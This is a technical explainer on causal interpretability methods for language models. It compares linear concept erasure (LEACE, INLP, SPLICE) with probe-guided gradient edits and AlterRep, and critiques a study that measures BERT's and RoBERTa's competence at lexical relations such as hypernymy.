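A layer can also recover a property from information that linear methods miss. Suppose a property holds when two coordinates have the same sign, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have it, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) don't. Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear classifier could separate them, and LEACE would leave all four states unchanged. The next layer of a language model isn't linear and could compute whether the signs match. Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that only the final layer has to make information linearly separable for the output. Linear removal is therefore more likely to miss information in early and middle layers.

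Belrose and colleagues delete a property at the input of every layer to keep later layers from restoring it, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit the deletions in order because each one changes the states that reach the next layer. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions left it at 0.69. Another linear method with a similar guarantee raised it to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to collateral damage, so the size of such an effect doesn't reflect the property's importance alone.

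Scrubbing still removes only linear information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) matches the groups' full distributions as well as their averages, but it must trade thorough removal against keeping other information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a neural probe instead of a linear one. Neither method can rule out every possible encoding of the property. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method could do so without destroying much other information, because a state could in principle hold information in encrypted form.

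### From one word to two

All these experiments label individual words, but hypernymy is a relation between two words. "Device" is the category in (laser, device) but the member in (device, object), so it has no single label to delete. The closest thing to a relation in *Amnesic Probing* is the dependency label, which records the type of link a word has to another word but doesn't identify that other word.

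One could join the states of both words into a vector of 1,536 numbers and run INLP or LEACE on that, but a linear classifier on the joined vector can only add a score for the first word to a score for the second. Consider two true pairs, laser–device and sparrow–bird, and two false ones, laser–bird and sparrow–device. If each word has the same state in both of its pairs, the scores of the true pairs have the same total as the scores of the false pairs, because the same four words occur in both. So no linear classifier can score both true pairs above zero and both false pairs below it.

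The average joined state is also the same for the true and false pairs, so LEACE would change nothing. This is the matching-signs problem again, with one coordinate in each word. In a less balanced set, a linear classifier could do well by learning that words like "device" are often categories. Deleting that information would damage the model's knowledge of which words are categories, but could leave intact its knowledge of which category a laser belongs to.

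The classifier could work if the model had already combined the two words into one state that encodes whether they match. But a cloze prompt leaves out the answer, so the run contains no state for "device" that could be edited.

### Sparing related information

Even for a property of a single word, removal takes correlated information with it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, extend LEACE with a second condition to limit this. If *z* is the property to delete and *y* the one to keep, their projection *P* must satisfy

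*P* Cov(*x*, *z*) = 0 and *P* Cov(*x*, *y*) = Cov(*x*, *y*)

SPLICE makes the smallest change of any projection that meets both conditions. No projection can meet both if *z* and *y* covary with exactly the same directions. The extra condition makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained afterwards without regularization (a penalty on large weights), because SPLICE and LEACE delete the same directions and differ only in how they adjust the rest. The condition does matter when the model's later layers stay frozen, as they do in an intervention.

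Holstege and colleagues used two projection methods, LEACE and SPLICE, to try to remove gender stereotypes about words like "plumber" and "nurse" from the last layer of three Llama models while keeping the factual gender of words like "waiter" and "waitress". They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, but they also changed the effect of factual gender. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. The factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.0 to 7.7 after LEACE and to 13.4 after SPLICE.

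SPLICE preserved more factual information than LEACE, but in Llama 2 it made the model rely on that information well beyond the original level. In an experiment on relations, this increase would be an off-relation effect. Keeping a covariance fixed in one layer doesn't keep the model's behaviour fixed. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers, where causal tracing located factual recall in GPT-2 XL.

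He and colleagues show that removing one property and sparing a related one can conflict in principle. Let *z* be the property to delete and *w* the one to keep, both with the values 0 and 1. Suppose an edit removes *z* completely from the averages within each group, so that all items with *w* = 1 average *m*₁ and all items with *w* = 0 average *m*₀, whatever their value of *z*. Over the whole population, the averages for *z* = 1 and *z* = 0 then differ by

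[Pr(*w* = 1 | *z* = 1) − Pr(*w* = 1 | *z* = 0)] × (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

If *z* and *w* are associated, the first factor isn't zero, so the difference can be zero only if *m*₁ = *m*₀. In that case, a linear classifier can't read *w* either. An edit can hide *z* from linear classifiers overall or within each group, but it can't do both and keep *w* readable.

Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed in *Null It Out* that gender may be undetectable in vectors across all professions but detectable among nurses, so they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession. With TC-LEACE, He and colleagues apply the same idea to LEACE, deleting only the differences within each group. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the presence of a chest tube is closely associated with a collapsed lung. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE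 left about as much of this information but recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost. These are image models, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on relations in a language model.

For hypernymy, a within-group deletion would remove the information in a state about a thing's category that its use doesn't already imply. This seems closer to isolating one relation than deleting everything correlated with that relation. But a model could still infer "device" from what lasers are used for, so a correct answer after the edit wouldn't show that the removal had failed.

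## Probe-guided edits: damaging a value or replacing it

Linear deletion can't give a property a new value, and it misses relations that depend on how two words match. Probe attacks avoid both limits. The researcher trains a probe, which can be a nonlinear neural network, and then moves the hidden state in a direction that changes the probe's output. The technique comes from work on image classifiers, where a small, calculated change to a photograph's pixels makes the classifier mislabel the image. In a language model, the researcher changes the coordinates of a hidden state instead of pixels, with the probe as the classifier.

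### Following a probe's gradient

An attack has four steps:

1. Train a probe on hidden states from one layer. Its loss *L*(*h*, *y*) is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to label *y*.
2. For a new sentence, calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to the hidden state *h*, keeping the probe's weights fixed.
3. Move *h* along the gradient or against it, without changing any coordinate by more than a chosen limit *ε*.
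4. Resume the run with the edited state *h*′ and compare the predictions.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes the third step a single move. It changes every coordinate by exactly *ε*, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. For a linear function, no other change within the limit has a larger effect. With 768 slopes of size 0.1 and *ε* = 0.1, the small changes add up to 0.1 × 0.1 × 768, or about 7.7. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically add up to only about 0.28. In a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s, changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

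A nonlinear probe's slopes change as the state moves, so one large step may go in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents as a multi-step version of FGSM, takes many steps of a smaller size *α* and recalculates the gradient each time. After each step, an operation written Π pulls back any coordinate that has passed the limit. Both methods come in two forms:

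| | Damage the present value *y* | Put in a new value *y*′ |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | *h*′ = *h* + *ε* sgn ∇*L*(*h*, *y*) | *h*′ = *h* − *ε* sgn ∇*L*(*h*, *y*′) |
| PGD, each step | *h* ← Π[*h* + *α* sgn ∇*L*(*h*, *y*)] | *h* ← Π[*h* − *α* sgn ∇*L*(*h*, *y*′)] |

Damaging a value (the non-targeted form) raises the probe's loss on the value the state currently encodes. Replacing it (the targeted form) lowers the loss on a value the researcher chooses. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes both forms for images.

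The signs are easy to mix up. In a later version of their paper, from a 2024 workshop, Davies and colleagues describe FGSM as lowering the loss on a new value *y*′, but the formula they print is

*h*′ = *h* + *ε* sgn ∇*L*(*y*′)

The plus sign should be a minus. With a plus, the formula pushes the state away from the new value, so an attack meant to weaken hypernymy would strengthen it. This is probably a misprint, because the PGD formula in the same appendix and both formulas in an earlier version combine the plus sign with the original label, which is correct for damage.

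The choice of *ε* is a compromise. Davies and colleagues tried four limits from 0.01 to 0.3 and reported results for 0.1. Smaller limits changed only a few answers, while at 0.3 even random changes did considerable damage. Their PGD attack took 40 steps of 0.01, enough to move a coordinate four times as far as the 0.1 limit allows, so the limit can strongly affect where the attack ends up.

The edits changed only the final layer's state at the blank, where BERT can no longer restore a damaged property from other words. But an attack there can't detect a property that BERT used only in earlier layers.

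### With a yes/no probe, the two forms coincide

Suppose a probe computes a score *s*(*h*) and converts it into the probability that a relation holds, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). The cross-entropy loss is −log *p* for the label "holds" and −log(1 − *p*) for "does not hold". The gradients are

∇*L*(*h*, holds) = −(1 − *p*) ∇*s*

∇*L*(*h*, does not hold) = *p* ∇*s*

Take a pair of words for which the relation holds. Damage raises the loss on "holds", so FGSM adds *ε* sgn(−(1 − *p*) ∇*s*). Replacement lowers the loss on "does not hold", so FGSM subtracts *ε* sgn(*p* ∇*s*). Because *p* and 1 − *p* are both positive, they don't affect the signs, and in both cases the change is

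−*ε* sgn(∇*s*)

The two forms of FGSM therefore produce the same edited state. So do the two forms of PGD, because they start from the same point and take the same step each time. This is true for both linear and nonlinear probes, even when the probe misclassified the original state.

The equivalence makes some inconsistent descriptions harmless. Davies and colleagues called their attacks untargeted in the earlier version and targeted in the later one, but with a yes/no probe the correct formulas for both give the same edit. Canby and colleagues write that their attacks lower the loss on the opposite value, but the formula they print raises a loss and has no separate symbol for a new value. If the label in that formula is the property's current value, the discrepancy doesn't matter, because both properties in their experiment (the grammatical number of the subject and of another noun) have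 only two values.

The equivalence depends on using only the sign of the gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant of FGSM that uses the gradient itself. With a yes/no probe, damage and replacement would still point in the same direction, but their lengths would be in the ratio (1 − *p*) to *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe gives the relation. If *p* were 99%, the replacement step would be 99 times as long as the damage step.

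In practice, non-targeted attacks, which damage a value, need a size limit more than targeted attacks, which replace it. Damage raises a loss that has no upper bound, so without a limit the state could keep moving indefinitely. The loss for replacement can't fall below zero, so further changes eventually reduce it very little.

LEACE tries to remove a property, whereas the non-targeted form only damages its value. If the attack succeeds, the probe's output moves towards a confident "does not hold" rather than settling at 50%. For Canby and colleagues, ideal removal would leave every value equally likely, so they group FGSM and PGD with replacement methods.

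### Attacking a relation between two words

The relation probe of Davies and colleagues takes two BERT states as input, one at the blank and one for a candidate answer. To get the second state, they run BERT again with the blank filled in. For a true pair, they use the correct answer ("A laser is a device which creates coherent light"). For a false pair, they use the answer to another prompt about the same relation, such as "plant". The attack alters both states, but only the one at the blank goes back into BERT.

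The false pairs are a sensible choice because "plant" is also a category, so a probe can't separate the pairs only by learning which words tend to be categories. It also matters that the probe is nonlinear. A linear probe would have the same gradient at the blank for every candidate, so the attack would push every blank in the same direction. A nonlinear probe can produce a different direction for each candidate. For example, if its score is *h*(blank) · *A* *h*(word), where *A* is a matrix of weights, the gradient at the blank is *A* *h*(word), which changes with the word.

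Because of this flexibility, a probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones by detecting whether the state at the blank already makes the candidate word likely. BERT often predicts the right answer, so this shortcut would work fairly well without any representation of hypernymy. An attack on such a probe would directly make "device" less likely, and could also make correct answers about other relations less likely.

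### With three values, damage and replacement differ

Suppose a linear probe predicts a city's country from its hidden state and, for Paris, scores France 2, Italy 1 and Japan 0. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each country's score is that country's probability, minus 1 if the country is the label. The table shows which way each form of attack pushes the scores, and the result of one FGSM step in the simplest case, where the hidden state's three coordinates are the scores themselves.

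| | France | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Original probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Push when damaging "France" | −0.335 | +0.245 | +0.090 |
| Push when targeting "Japan" | −0.665 | −0.245 | +0.910 |
| Scores after damage, *ε* = 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Scores after targeting, *ε* = 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.2 |

Both edits leave France at 0.8 and Japan at 1.2. They differ only in Italy's score, which becomes the highest after the damaging edit and the lowest after the targeted edit.

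When the attack damages "France", 73% of the upward push goes to Italy, the runner-up. In the three-coordinate example, these proportions don't affect the FGSM step, which moves each coordinate by the same amount, and Italy ends with the highest score only because it started ahead of Japan. In a real hidden state, each country's weights are spread over hundreds of coordinates. If the weights are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero, the FGSM step changes the scores roughly in proportion to the push, so Italy gains more than Japan.

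A non-targeted attack on a probe with several values therefore replaces the old value with one that the probe, rather than the researcher, determines. Similarly, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) notes that attacks on images that only raise the loss on the correct class don't specify which wrong class results, whereas targeting the least likely class can produce odder mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

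Damage also changes the top answer more easily than a targeted edit does. In the example, damage puts Italy ahead of France once *ε* exceeds 0.5, but a targeted edit needs an *ε* above 1 to put Japan first. If both edits use the same limit, damage may change more answers just because the runner-up is closer than the target.

A targeted edit also has to lower the old value's score. Raising Japan's score alone could raise France's even more if their weights are similar. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by following the gradient of the difference between two of the model's own output scores, without using a probe.

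The same reasoning applies to relations. A probe that chose between "is a", "is part of" and "is used for" would allow targeted edits, such as changing "is a" to "is used for". But damaging "is a" would tend to strengthen whichever of the other two had the higher probe score. The attack would then cause an off-relation effect even if the model stored all three relations separately.

### Replacement without a size limit

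In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used targeted edits to test whether BERT uses the grammatical structure of a sentence. "The woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling" has two valid structures. The missing verb is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. The study's most successful probes estimate the number of steps between each pair of words in a sentence's tree diagram. For each of 243 such sentences, Tucker and colleagues moved BERT's hidden states until the probe's output matched one structure as closely as possible, then returned to the original states and did the same for the other structure.

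This pairing is a good control for general damage, which should affect the verb in much the same way whichever structure the edit targets. But a model that uses the structure should favour "were" after one edit and "was" after the other. Both structures are also valid readings, so the edited states should correspond to something BERT could represent.

With a three-layer probe, edits toward the plural structure raised the combined probability of plural verbs in layers 6 to 14 and in some others. In layers 4 to 21, they raised it more than edits toward the singular structure did. A second set of 60 sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ____ ran", gave similar results for the choice between an adverb ("immediately") and a noun or pronoun ("she"). A linear version of the probe worked worse. Probes for each word's depth in the tree were also accurate, but edits based on them had no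 consistent effect, which suggests that BERT relies on something closer to the distances between words in the tree.

Tucker and colleagues found no consistent effect in another version of BERT, which its developers had trained further to answer questions. For example, "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" leaves open whether the women were desperate. The model's answer to that question depended more on which layer they edited than on which structure they aimed for. A probe recovered the intended structure from the edited states, and they took this as a sign that the model doesn't use it. This check is weak because the edit had adjusted the states specifically to satisfy a probe, so agreement was almost certain. A separately trained probe would have been more informative.

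These edits had no size limit. The procedure stopped only when the probe's loss had not improved for 5,000 updates in a row. At the chosen setting, each update moves a coordinate by roughly 0.0001 at most, so a thousand updates in one direction would reach the limit of 0.1 that Davies and colleagues used.

Davies and colleagues warn that attacks without a limit may damage states indiscriminately. The results for the paired structures partly counter this objection, because indiscriminate damage wouldn't favour different verbs for different structures. But for the sentences about falling, Tucker and colleagues compared only five words ("was", "is", "were", "are" and "as") and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. If an edit had made BERT give an unrelated word the highest probability, these figures wouldn't have shown it.

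In the earlier version of their paper, Davies and colleagues contrast their untargeted, size-limited attacks with the targeted, unlimited ones of Tucker and colleagues. The two studies also edit different properties, so we can't tell from their results which difference matters. Because Davies and colleagues use a yes/no probe, making their attacks targeted would change nothing, and the size limit is the more important part of the contrast. To separate the effects of aim and size, one would need to run both forms of attack at several matched sizes, using a probe with at least three values.

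### Reflecting a state instead of deleting part of it

AlterRep, the method introduced in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, replaces a value without using gradients. It starts from the directions that INLP finds, *w*₁ to *w*ₘ, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1 here. INLP would delete the part of the state that lies along these directions and leave the remainder, *h*ᴺ. AlterRep puts the deleted part back with whichever sign the researcher chooses:

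*h*⁺ = *h*ᴺ + *α* Σ |*w*ᵢ · *h*| *w*ᵢ

*h*⁻ = *h*ᴺ − *α* Σ |*w*ᵢ · *h*| *w*ᵢ

In these formulas, *α* is the strength of the edit, not the step size of PGD. With *α* = 0, the result is the same as INLP. With *α* = 1, components with the wrong sign change sign but keep their magnitude, and the others don't change. Larger values of *α* exaggerate the property.

In the earlier example of grammatical number, INLP moved a singular noun from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), which cut its score from 10 to 0. To make the noun plural with *α* = 1, AlterRep moves it the same distance again, to (−0.4, −2.2), where it scores −10. With *α* = 4, the noun ends up at (−4, −7) and scores −40.

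If the classifiers have no constant term and no original score is exactly zero, every INLP classifier assigns the chosen value to the edited state for any positive *α*, because *w*ᵢ · *h*⁻ = −*α*|*w*ᵢ · *h*|, which is negative. Gradient attacks don't guarantee this. The size of the new score is proportional to the size of the old one, so the edit hardly changes a noun with a score near zero but makes a strongly singular noun strongly plural.

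AlterRep and INLP can share the same classifiers, which makes them useful for comparing replacement with deletion. The size of the edit can confound this comparison, because a component that changes sign moves 1 + *α* times as far under AlterRep as under INLP, or five times as far when *α* = 4. Canby and colleagues compared the two methods in BERT's final layer and found replacement far more reliable. Their best setting was *α* = 0.1, where the factor is only 1.1, so edit size can't explain much of the difference if both methods used the same number of directions.

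### Moving a verb into a relative clause

The main test of AlterRep uses sentences like "The skater the officers love ____ happy". Here "the officers love" is a relative clause. The missing verb is outside this clause, so it should agree with "skater" and be "is". If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, editing the state at the blank to encode "inside the clause" should make "are" more likely, because the verb would then seem to belong with "officers".

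The researchers trained the INLP classifiers to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them, using 4,800 sentences for each of five types of clause. They also included sentences with nearly the same words but no relative clause, so that "book" was inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the training verbs were in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and plural, so the classifiers were unlikely to learn verb agreement itself.

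Each edit changed one layer, using eight directions and *α* = 4. The test measured the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". Before any edit, this share averaged 8% in sentences where the two nouns differ in number.

| Test in the smaller standard BERT | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns differ in number; edit to "inside" | More errors | Up to 14 points more, in layer 7 |
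| Nouns differ in number; edit to "outside" | Fewer errors | At most 2 points fewer, in layer 6, with overlapping error bars |
| Only sentences that BERT originally got wrong; edit to "outside" | Fewer errors | Up to 16 points fewer, in layer 6 |
| Both nouns have the same number | No change | No significant change |
| No relative clause | No change | No significant change |
| Directions learned from another type of clause | Same pattern, if BERT represents clauses in general | Same pattern, but smaller |
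| Ten random sets of eight directions | No pattern | Very small changes that fit none of the predictions |

The increase in errors is convincing because it appeared where grammar predicts it and not in the control sentences. An edit that only damaged BERT's representation of number should also have caused errors in "The officer ____ nice". Directions from other types of clause also worked, which makes it less likely that the edit relied on a quirk of one sentence pattern, although their smaller effect suggests that part of the representation is specific to each type.

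The effect appeared only in the middle layers (roughly layers 5 to 8 of 12), although a probe could detect clause boundaries with over 90% accuracy in every layer. BERT-large gave similar results in layers 12 to 17 of 24. In most of the smaller BERT models, only the edit to "inside" worked. The smallest model, which has two layers, showed no effect beyond that of random directions.

The evidence for the edit to "outside" is weaker. BERT already made few errors, so the edit had little room to improve it. The 16-point reduction was measured on sentences chosen because BERT had got them wrong, and almost any disturbance could lower the error rate in such a group.

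Even the edit to "inside" raised the probability of an error to only about 22%, so BERT still usually preferred the right verb. The boundary may be one of several cues that BERT uses, or the eight directions may have missed part of BERT's representation of the boundary. The edit also left the states of the other words unchanged, and later layers could have recovered the true boundary from them.

A stronger edit wouldn't necessarily give a clearer answer, because at *α* = 8, and to a lesser degree at 6, errors also began to rise in the control sentences, though much less than in the test sentences. The researchers suggest that such large edits may push states too far from those that BERT normally produces.

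AlterRep suits this experiment because each word is either inside a relative clause or outside it. It has the same difficulty as INLP with hypernymy, which is a relation between two words.

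## Fourteen lexical relations in BERT and RoBERTa: damage and replacement compared

Davies and colleagues used probe attacks to test relations between words, including the hypernymy between "laser" and "device", and revised the study several times. The March 2023 version describes attacks that damage a relation, and reports how far the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa falls. Later versions describe attacks that give the relation a new value, and report a "competence score" instead. Every probe in the study gives a yes-or-no answer, and with such probes the two kinds of attack produce the same edited state. The versions therefore differ in how the researchers judged the models' answers, and don't provide a comparison of damage with replacement.

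### Competence as a claim about causes

The word "competence" comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated what speakers know about their language from how well they use it on a given occasion. Davies and colleagues give it a causal definition, in which a model is competent at a task if its answers depend on the properties that determine the right answer and not on others that only accompany it. In "orangutans, a genus of apes, are primates", the verb is "are" because "orangutans" is plural, and the inserted phrase makes no difference. If the task is instead to say what orangutans are, the answer depends on hypernymy and not on grammatical number.

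BERT had already done poorly on hypernymy by this standard. Davies and colleagues cite earlier tests in which its accuracy dropped sharply when "an apple is a ____" became "apples are ____s", and in which it gave very similar answers to "is a" and "is not a". Like the failures on the altered LAMA prompts, these results leave open how much hypernymy contributes, which the attacks were supposed to measure.

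### Fifteen tasks, fifteen probes

LAMA has prompts for 14 ConceptNet relations: IsA (hypernymy), HasA, PartOf, MadeOf, HasProperty, AtLocation, UsedFor, CapableOf, ReceivesAction, HasSubEvent, HasPrerequisite, MotivatedByGoal, CausesDesire and NotDesires. The March 2023 version adds a second hypernymy task based on HyperLex, a set of word pairs that people rated for how strongly one is a kind of the other. If the probes for both hypernymy tasks found the same representation, an attack on either probe should damage both tasks. The other 13 ConceptNet relations served as controls.

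For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 80% of the prompts to training, 10% to tuning and 10% to testing. IsA has about 2,000 prompts, so about 200 were used for testing. Each task had its own probe, a network with two hidden layers and 1.77 million weights that takes as input the state at the blank and the state of a candidate answer. Each training prompt supplied one true pair and one false pair, so the IsA probe had about 3,200 training pairs and more than 500 weights per pair. A network that large could memorise its training data, so the researchers kept the version of each probe that did best on the tuning prompts.

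They then attacked every probe on the test prompts of every task, using FGSM with a limit of 0.1 per coordinate. This gives a grid of 15 probes by 15 tasks for each model. If each attack affected only its target relation, the damage would appear only on the diagonal, where probe and task match, and in the two cells that pair the probe for one hypernymy task with the other hypernymy task.

### The effect on accuracy

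The grid gives relative changes in accuracy, so −0.167 means that accuracy fell by 16.7% of its original value, for example from 30% to 25%. The values below are for the two hypernymy tasks, each attacked through its own probe.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HyperLex | −0.167 | −0.517 |
| IsA | −0.017 | −0.068 |

RoBERTa lost about half of its correct answers on HyperLex, which is a large effect. The IsA result for BERT is close to nothing. If BERT originally got a third of the 200 test prompts right, a relative loss of 1.7% is about one prompt. (The figures are averages over several runs, 4 according to the main text and 10 according to the appendix.)

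The wording of the prompts may explain why two tasks about the same relation differ so much. Some IsA prompts include extra clues, like "creates coherent light", which may make the model favor one answer so strongly that a small edit can't change it. HyperLex has only word pairs, so its prompts probably offer fewer clues. IsA is a poor task for checking whether the HyperLex attack carries over, because even the attack designed for IsA barely changed BERT's accuracy.

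The other cells are more troubling. In RoBERTa, attacking the PartOf probe lowered accuracy on HasProperty by 22%, almost four times the 5.9% drop from attacking the HasProperty probe itself.

In the grid, a task's own probe did more damage than the average probe for 11 of the 15 tasks in BERT and 7 of the 15 in RoBERTa. If matching the probe to the task made no difference, we would expect about half, and 11 or more would occur by chance roughly 6% of the time. Even by this lenient standard, which requires a probe to do more damage than the average probe but not more than every other probe, there is only a hint of specificity in BERT and none in RoBERTa.

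Davies and colleagues interpret the off-relation effects as a sign that the models' representations of these relations are entangled, so that damaging one damages others. That may be true, but by their own framework, the attack may just have been imprecise, or the model may not rely on the expected relations, and the grid can't separate these possibilities. Another, simpler explanation is that the probes themselves don't distinguish one relation from another.

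### A probe can succeed without learning its relation

This explanation is an inference from the published training procedure. The false pairs for each probe use wrong answers from the same task, such as "plant" for the laser prompt, so an IsA probe is never trained on a pair of words linked by any other relation.

In "A laser is used for ____", the answer "surgery" fits the blank but isn't a category of laser, so a probe that had learned hypernymy should output "no". The training data contain no such pair, so a probe that outputs "yes" for any fitting word would do just as well in training and tuning. It could find fitting words through the shortcut described earlier, by checking whether the state at the blank already favours the candidate.

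If all 15 probes learned this shortcut, an attack on any of them would make the correct word less likely, whatever the prompt was about. The damage would spread over the whole grid, and some off-diagonal cells would exceed the diagonal by chance or because one probe had learned the shortcut better than another. The RoBERTa results roughly fit this description. BERT could produce such a grid even if it stored the 14 relations in completely separate places.

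Another shortcut could let the probe sort true from false pairs by the candidate's state, without using the blank. To get the state of a false candidate, the researchers ran BERT on a sentence such as "A laser is a plant which creates coherent light". BERT computes that state from the whole sentence, so it may well reflect that "plant" is out of place.

In that case the probe's output would hardly depend on the blank, so its gradient there would be tiny. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so the attack would still move almost every coordinate of the blank by the full 0.1, in a nearly arbitrary direction that has little to do with any relation. The models' answers might change considerably, but the change would reveal little about hypernymy.

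A smaller problem is that a pair treated as false may be true. If the listed answer for a dog is "animal", the procedure could pick "mammal" as the wrong answer. Davies and colleagues report that no prompt in their data has two listed answers, but a correct word can be missing from the list.

Two fairly easy tests would show how much the shortcuts matter. The first is to run the IsA probe on true and false pairs from UsedFor. If the probe tells them apart, it has learned something more general than hypernymy. The second is to retrain the probe with additional false pairs in which the word fits the blank but the relation is different, such as "surgery" above. If the off-relation damage shrank, the entanglement was at least partly in the probes. If the damage stayed the same, there would be a much more convincing case that the models themselves entangle the relations.

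### From damage to new values

The later versions drop HyperLex and keep the 14 LAMA relations. The description of the attacks changed gradually. In the November 2023 version, Davies and colleagues still write of "damaging" representations in the abstract, but in the body they argue that earlier methods only neutralised a property, whereas measuring competence requires edits that encode "specific counterfactual values". On a 2024 poster, they say their interventions must be nonlinear, because the properties are relations, and counterfactual, because the goal is to measure competence.

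Their general definition of competence helps to explain the second requirement. It compares the model with an ideal causal diagram of the task, over many settings of all the properties at once:

competence = average similarity between *M*(*x* | do(*z*)) and *G*(*x* | do(*z*))

Here *M* is the model, *G* is the diagram, *x* is a prompt, and *z* is a setting (a value for every property). The definition adapts a measure for interchange interventions, which copy part of a hidden state from a run on another input. Davies and colleagues see an advantage in not needing a state from a real input, because their edits could create combinations of properties that never occur together in ordinary text. Researchers could then predict how a model would behave in unfamiliar conditions. Davies and colleagues also note that there may be no hidden state that corresponds to such a combination.

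In terms of the diagram, the experiment uses only two of the 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible settings of the 14 yes-or-no relations for each prompt. The researchers assume that the relation being tested starts at 1 and the other 13 start at 0. They then make 14 edits, each of which sets one relation to 0. Thirteen of these edits leave the setting unchanged because the relation is already at 0. The remaining edit sets the tested relation to 0, which leaves a prompt with no relation at all.

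Davies and colleagues note that, according to the ideal diagram, the 13 other edits should have no effect. In practice, they do change BERT's state. FGSM moves the state by the full amount even if the probe already gives the desired output, so an attack on the PartOf probe shifts the state for the laser prompt as far as an attack on the IsA probe does. Some off-relation change is therefore likely regardless of how BERT represents relations. A rule that left the state alone whenever the probe already output "no" would match the diagram better, but only if the PartOf probe output "no" for "laser" and "device". A probe that had learned the shortcut would output "yes".

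### No replacement answer

Davies and colleagues calculate the competence score by comparing the model's *k* highest-ranked words before and after each edit. They take the proportion of words that are new if the edit was to the relation under test, and the proportion that stayed if it was to any other relation. They then average these proportions over all prompts, all 14 edits and all values of *k* from 1 to 10.

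Suppose BERT's top three words for the laser prompt are "device", "tool" and "machine". After the IsA edit, they are "plant", "tool" and "animal". Two of the three are new, so this edit scores 2/3. After the UsedFor edit, they are "device", "tool" and "weapon". This edit also scores 2/3, because two of the original words remain.

The score doesn't depend on what the new words are or which answer is correct. "Plant" raises the score as much as "beam" or "light" would, because the diagram's only prediction for the IsA edit is that the old words should disappear. If BERT had originally ranked "plant" first and the edit had replaced it with "device", the score would go up in the same way.

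So the later versions describe replacement but test it with a criterion that suits removal, because "the relation does not hold" doesn't determine a particular word. One could delete hypernymy with a projection method, calculate the same score and interpret it in the same way.

The research on images that inspired the method didn't have this difficulty, because its edits produced pictures that anyone could check by looking, and the hypernymy edit has no equivalent. In work from 2018, Kos, Fischer and Song trained a classifier on the internal codes of a network that compresses and redraws pictures. They edited a code until the classifier assigned it to a chosen class, then had the network draw the result. If the edit succeeded, the picture showed the chosen class.

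A model that does use hypernymy also seems unable to achieve a perfect result, because the IsA edit would have to replace all ten of the model's top words. Without hypernymy, a competent speaker would still know that the blank needs a singular noun and that the sentence concerns light, so some of the original words would probably remain.

The 2024 workshop version also restricts each model to words that are the correct answer to at least one prompt in the same task, to avoid penalising a model for calling a dog a "mammal" when the listed answer is "animal". For IsA, every permitted word is therefore a category of something, so the restriction gives the model part of the knowledge being tested and leaves only the choice between categories. It also hides some kinds of general damage. For example, if an edit made "the" the most likely word, the results would not show it.

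### A model that never changes scores 0.929

The published score merges two quantities that a reader needs separately. Let *a* be the proportion of top words that change after an edit to the relation under test, and *b* the average proportion that change after edits to the other 13. It follows from the formula that

score = (*a* + 13(1 − *b*)) / 14

A useful experiment would show that *a* is much larger than *b*. But *a* has a weight of only 1/14 in the score, so even a perfect on-relation effect adds just 0.071. The other 13/14 measures how stable the answers are under edits to other relations. The table gives the score for several hypothetical models.

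| Hypothetical model | Change after own-relation edit (*a*) | Change after other edits (*b*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the relation under test | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| Never changes its answers | 0% | 0% | 0.929 |
| Changes half of them, whatever the edit | 50% | 50% | 0.500 |
| Always changes after its own edit | 100% | 66.7% | 0.381 |
| Changes equally after every edit | 63.9% | 63.9% | 0.381 |
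| Never changes after its own edit | 0% | 59.0% | 0.381 |
| Always changes all of them | 100% | 100% | 0.071 |

A program that filled every blank with the same ten words would score 0.929 without using hypernymy or anything else in the prompt. Davies and colleagues compare their results only with the last row, a model that changes all its answers after every edit. That baseline is very low. Any model scores higher if the other edits leave more than 1/13 (about 8%) of its answers unchanged, even if it never responds to the relation under test.

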